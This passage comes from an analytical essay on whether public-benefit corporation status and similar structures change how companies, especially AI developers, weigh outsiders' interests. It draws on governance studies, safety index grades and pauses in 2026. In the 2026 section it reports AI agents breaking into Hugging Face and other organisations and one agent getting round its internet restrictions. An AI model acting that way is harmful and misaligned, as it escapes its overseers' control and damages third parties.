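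The second is to borrow money on terms that penalise a change of mission, and use it to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Scholars have proposed "flexible low-yield paper", a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the social purpose. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, including $10 billion it has just borrowed this way, and would have to give the lenders 10% of its shares if it dropped PBC status. After subtracting the debt, its existing shareholders' stake is worth $490 billion. If the loan turned into shares, their stake would be worth 90% of $500 billion, or $450 billion. Dropping PBC status would therefore have to add more than $44 billion to the company's value for them to gain.

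The loan needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as the filing of a charter amendment with the state. xAI's May 2024 filing would have met that condition, however quietly the company made it. A vaguer trigger, such as "neglecting safety", would lead to years of litigation.

Finding lenders is harder, because they would have to accept low interest for the sake of the mission. *Amoral Drift* doubts there are enough of them, since startups have to borrow from wealthy people and institutions. Anthropic no longer has that limitation, because a listed company can borrow from anyone with savings.

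## Judging whether the form changes what companies do

Founders who accept a lower share price to protect a mission are counting on the protection to change how the company behaves. The ideal test, which nobody has run, would assign legal forms to companies at random and measure how much each company harmed outsiders. Researchers have mostly studied things that are easier to count, such as funding, patents and survival. Their results are better evidence on whether a company can stay viable with an unusual form than on whether the form protects anyone.

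### Whether investors avoid PBCs

In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon looked for every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. They found 295, including MPower, the student lender in the *Drakes Landing* case. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds, and ten of them received more than half of the money. Most of the backers were conventional investors, and nine of the ten that took part in the largest rounds were seeking an ordinary profit.

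The PBCs' median funding round was smaller than the median of almost 22,000 rounds in which the same investors funded other companies, and the gap grew as companies matured.

| Stage of funding | Median PBC round | Median round for other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a short training programme for startups) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
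| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The last row would worry an AI developer most, because developing frontier models requires very large, late-stage funding rounds. But it includes only 75 PBC rounds, and Dorff and colleagues could not tell whether investors distrusted the form or the companies needed less money. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised more than $100 billion each, so the form doesn't cap how much a company can raise.

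*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), a newer study, is more favourable to PBCs. It uses the full Delaware register, which also fills the largest gap in the Grunin Center's count. Delaware had registered more than 6,000 PBCs by the end of 2024. Of the startups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other corporations. Excluding companies that became PBCs after their founding and comparing startups founded in the same year removes about half of that difference. The rest remains after adjustments for industry and location.

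The average PBC deal in the newer data was slightly larger than the average for other companies ($20.3 million against $18.8 million). This seems to contradict the earlier study, possibly because a few very large rounds can raise an average without changing the median, and because the newer data run two years longer. PBCs were also somewhat more likely to go public than other companies with the same investors.

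Good startups might choose the PBC form and investors might tolerate it. Chen and Mezzanotti tested this with 372 companies that both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% converted during or after the quarter of their first venture investment, when the investors could probably have blocked the change. So the investors at least tolerated the form, and some may have asked for it.

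Part of the explanation is that some investors want a social return. A venture firm became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with social aims. When US states told their public pension funds to consider only financial returns, the share of new startups in those states that chose the PBC form fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Investor interest in PBCs can therefore fall for political reasons unrelated to the company, so a developer that relies on it has reason to raise money while it lasts.

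All of this concerns access to capital. The one result Chen and Mezzanotti report about conduct is that PBCs file more patents on environmental technology than other startups, though not more patents overall. That suggests the companies work on different things. But a patent doesn't show that the environment benefited, and founders who care about the environment were already more likely to choose the form. Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs keep their social promises.

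### Laws that let directors consider stakeholders

Constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, give researchers something closer to an experiment. States adopted them in different years, and most companies did not choose the timing. Researchers can measure how much companies changed after their state passed a statute, then subtract the change over the same years at companies in states without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of trends that affect all of them equally.

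*The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) found that companies under the new statutes filed more patents and that other inventors cited those patents more often. Citations rose by at least 6.3%, according to MIT News. A second study of the same laws, *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance*, found that they raised sales growth by 1.7%, with a larger effect in companies that rely heavily on labour. It also found better-quality innovation, which is some confirmation of the first result.

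States often passed these statutes alongside other laws against hostile takeovers. Managers who no longer feared a takeover might have started longer research projects whatever they thought about stakeholders. The study also measured outcomes for the company rather than for outsiders. Flammer and Kacperczyk think the statutes worked by encouraging experimentation, and one of them told MIT News that people became more willing to take risks. That is welcome in most industries, but at an AI developer more experimentation could increase the danger to outsiders.

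Some of the newer evidence is less positive. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025) studied a change in Nevada's law that gave managers more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholder wealth. According to Chen and Mezzanotti's summary, governance worsened and investment fell at the affected listed companies. The effect of loosening the duty to shareholders is therefore unsettled, even for company performance.

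In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined whether directors protected other people when they were free to, which is much closer to a founder's concern. They read the terms of 105 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all in the 18 states in the sample with constituency statutes. Employees and suppliers had a lot to lose because private equity buyers have strong reasons to cut costs, and the directors could have asked for protection for them as part of the deal.

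Shareholders received a good price, and executives often obtained extra payments and a job with the new owner. In 95% of the deals, the directors negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to dismiss employees, and the few exceptions gave employees no right to enforce the promise. Consumers, creditors and the environment got almost nothing beyond a few vague pledges about local investment or keeping a headquarters in place. The published article, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), calls the protections that did appear "generally cosmetic".

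Bebchuk and colleagues attribute the directors' behavior to incentives. Directors and executives gain when the sale price rises, and a promise to keep workers on would lower it. The researchers also considered whether directors had misunderstood the statutes or feared that shareholders would vote the deal down, but found neither explanation convincing.

The directors in this study may have treated people better earlier, when they still needed the staff's goodwill, because a sale was the last decision most of them made for the company. The study also covers contract terms and doesn't show how many people the buyers dismissed. But it is the only study here that directly examines directors choosing between shareholders' money and other people's interests, and they chose the money almost every time.

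This result is consistent with the one about patents. Treating employees well can pay for itself through better research, and a law that reassures managers may encourage it, but in a sale, protecting employees lowers the price. The release decision described earlier resembles the sale, since the company gains $1.5 billion by exposing outsiders to $9.5 billion of expected harm. On this evidence, a board that is allowed but not required to refuse will probably go ahead with the release.

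PBC directors are required, not just permitted, to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. Nobody has repeated the study for PBCs, and *Drakes Landing* is a discouraging first case because the students the company existed to serve hardly came up. Directors' incentives are also similar if they own shares and shareholders elect them. Researchers could learn a lot by reading the terms of past PBC sales and counting the promises made to anyone other than investors.

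### Foundation owners and employee directors

Most of the evidence on structures that change who holds the votes comes from Europe. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that combined finance, investment and employment.

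Part of the difference in survival may come from selection. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already profitable and stable, and such companies tend to last under any owner. Denmark's laws and tax rules also suit foundation ownership, unlike those of the United States.

Even if foundations do cause companies to live longer, outsiders benefit only when the same danger threatens both them and the company. In the release example, a catastrophe would destroy the developer, so a foundation that values the company's survival has an extra reason to hesitate. But if the release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin and offered a $2 billion gain, the foundation would refuse it only if it valued the company's survival at more than $2 trillion, or four times the company's assets. A foundation might value an old family company that highly, but it would be unwise to count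 on it.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) reports an unusually good test of codetermination. Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, however small the company was. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while most older ones had to keep their employee directors. Two similar companies could therefore face different rules because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

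The companies with employee directors invested more, although standard theory predicted that owners would invest less if workers had a say, because workers could demand a share of the returns afterwards. These companies also outsourced less work. Their wages were no higher than elsewhere, and the effect on profits was unclear. These findings weaken Tirole's worry that sharing control deters investment, at least where shareholders still elect two-thirds of the board.

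In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) found something similar in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. They report slightly higher productivity and company survival, with at most small gains in job quality. Their interviews suggest that representatives mainly passed information between staff and managers, which is also the most useful thing employee directors could do at an AI developer.

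Neither study measured harm to customers or the public. The German companies were also mostly small, and employees had too few seats to block decisions. The results show that founders can give workers a minority of board seats without ruining the business, but they provide little evidence about whether the public would be safer.

### Three AI companies and one market

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, is the closest thing to a study of legal form among AI developers. It compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which between them have used most of the structures a founder might consider. OpenAI's changes of form are especially useful for comparison because its founders' original aims and much of its culture carried over from one form to the next.

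Lévesque compares each company's stated mission with its practices and finds that the missions hardly differ. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", which is very close to the public benefit in Anthropic's charter, although Alphabet's directors have no duty to pursue that aim. The practices also converge, and she concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

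Her reason is the cost of the technology. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company in that position has to keep investors interested to fund its computing, even if it has a duty to balance their interests with those of others.

Lévesque's argument about money is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts how Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is a clear case of a PBC giving up revenue for a stated principle, even if the refusal also won admirers. It is still consistent with a weaker version of Lévesque's claim, that financial interest usually prevails when a lot of money is at stake.

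The Pentagon case doesn't show that the PBC form worked, either. OpenAI, also a PBC, was seeking defence work, as were Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic had relaxed an earlier ban on military uses. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He also said the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

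### Safety scores by legal form

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave letter grades, which the institute converted to points (an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0) and averaged.

One of the six areas, governance and accountability, includes an indicator for the company's structure and mandate. A developer can gain marks just for being a PBC with a trust, so comparing grades by legal form is partly circular. To avoid this, the last column below averages the published grades in the other five areas.

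| Developer | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC; a trust elects some directors | 2.66 (C+) | B | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | PBC; a nonprofit appoints the board | 2.28 (C) | C | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a shareholder company | 2.01 (C) | C− | 2.00 |
| Meta | Shareholder company; founder has most votes | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 1.00 |
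| xAI | Unit of a shareholder company; founder has most votes | 0.65 (F) | F | 0.54 |

The two PBCs come first and second with or without the circular indicator, so it doesn't explain their lead. But removing it shrinks OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.27 points to 0.12, which is too small to mean much when experts are grading by judgement. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI, a wider gap than the 1.14 points between the PBC average and the average of the three shareholder companies. A developer's legal form allows a reasonable guess at its grade, but knowing who runs it would allow a better one.

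The remaining four developers are commercial companies in China and France, and all scored below 0.9. Different laws and smaller safety teams could explain these scores as easily as their legal form could.

The index also measures openness, which overlaps with safety but isn't the same thing. Companies gain marks for answering the institute's survey, which xAI did not do, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A careful company that said little publicly would score lower than its safety practices deserved.

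Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for their plans to keep very advanced AI under control, and Google DeepMind received a D. These plans matter most for the catastrophic risks that led founders to choose these structures, so if legal form made a large difference to how companies handle such risks, one would expect the widest gap here.

Changes in scores over time don't help much in judging the effect of the form. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, during its first months as a PBC, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Meta improved from a D to a D+ without changing its form. xAI would be a good test because it gave up its benefit status, but it did so in May 2024, before the first index came out that November, so there is no earlier score to compare.

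### What the companies gave up in 2026

Grades reward documents and procedures. A decision that costs money is better evidence of a company's priorities, and 2026 supplied several.

The clearest comparison is of promises to pause development, which two PBCs and two shareholder companies have all weakened or abandoned. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments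 have replaced it. The four companies lost nothing by retreating and remained free to keep selling.

Anthropic's directors could defend the change under their charter by pointing to less careful rivals. That argument could be correct, but Google DeepMind and Meta can make it too, and it would justify almost any release as long as such a rival exists. Later in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support a slowdown if competitors in several countries also stopped.

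The summer's pauses disrupted OpenAI's model development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it says in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Three days after news of that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

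Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company has published what these pauses cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for that figure. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5%, delaying it would cost about $67 million a week, or about $135 million for two weeks and $875 million for three months. Idle computers would add to the cost, although the company could use some of them for other work. Even the three-month figure is about 0.1% of OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. These are real sacrifices, but far smaller than the ones the PBC form and the Foundation are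 meant to allow.

They also came after something had gone wrong in public. A shareholder company whose software had just broken into another business would have to consider lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and its directors could pause training purely to protect the share price. What happened before the break-in is more telling. OpenAI's staff advised that the evaluation could continue, and the company's unusual structure didn't lead to a pause, even though one would have required little sacrifice at that point.

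Public pressure explains the shelved release less well, because OpenAI could have launched the model and tried to fix its problems afterwards. But nobody outside the company knows whether the Foundation's committee had any part in the decision.

Meta has no public benefit in its charter, but it says it did something similar. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. He had a motive for saying so, since he was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay supports that case. Still, if the delay was real, it shows that a shareholder company can hold back a product for the reason OpenAI gave. The decision depended on Zuckerberg, who can't lose a board election, so it is weak evidence about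 shareholder companies whose investors hold the votes.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both PBCs, have each announced a pause in training. Google DeepMind and Meta, on the shareholder-company side, do not appear to have announced a similar one. The PBCs may have paused because they were more concerned for outsiders, or because they were the companies that had incidents. A company that never pauses could be reckless, or it could have kept its agents under better control.

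### Why so few companies can't settle the question

The safety index includes five large Western developers, two of them PBCs. If legal form had nothing to do with the scores, the PBCs would still take the top two places one time in ten, since ten different pairs could fill them. Including the Chinese and French companies reduces that chance to one in 36, but only by adding companies that differ from Anthropic in nearly every other way.

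A larger sample wouldn't remove the main problem, which is that founders choose the legal form. Concern for safety probably led Anthropic's founders both to design a trust and to invest heavily in safety research. Suppose such concern adds 1.14 points to a company's score and the legal form adds nothing. If concerned founders always choose PBCs and other founders never do, PBCs will still score 1.14 points higher, as they did, and the gap could be mistaken for an effect of the form. To learn what the form adds, one would need to see Anthropic run by the same people as an ordinary shareholder company.

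Selection could also hide a real effect. Founders may adopt strong safeguards because they expect unusually heavy pressure from investors. If the safeguards only just offset that pressure, the company will behave like its rivals and the safeguards will appear to have no effect. Lévesque's finding that the three companies behave alike is compatible with this, although her own explanation is simpler and probably accounts for more.

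Outside pressures also make the companies behave more alike. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The deadlines had nothing to do with the companies' legal forms. Publicity has a similar effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, every developer knew that journalists and officials would ask about its own agents. Competition also narrows the differences, but by discouraging delay, because a company that delays alone is at a disadvantage.

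Better evidence could come from a rule that, like the German reform, assigned a structure to some developers and not others, by date of incorporation or by size. Researchers could then separate the effect of the form from that of the founders' motives. Abdul El-Sayed's plan to turn every frontier developer into a PBC wouldn't allow this, because no comparable company would be exempt. There are also too few frontier developers for precise statistics under any law. Researchers might learn more from smaller AI companies, which include enough PBCs to compare, although smaller companies have less opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

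For the largest developers, individual decisions will probably remain the best evidence. A decision is most informative if it was expensive, came before the danger became public, and was made by someone outside management over management's objections. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays. These may meet the second condition, but to judge the first and third, the public would need to know what each delay cost and whether OpenAI's managers would have launched on time without the committee.
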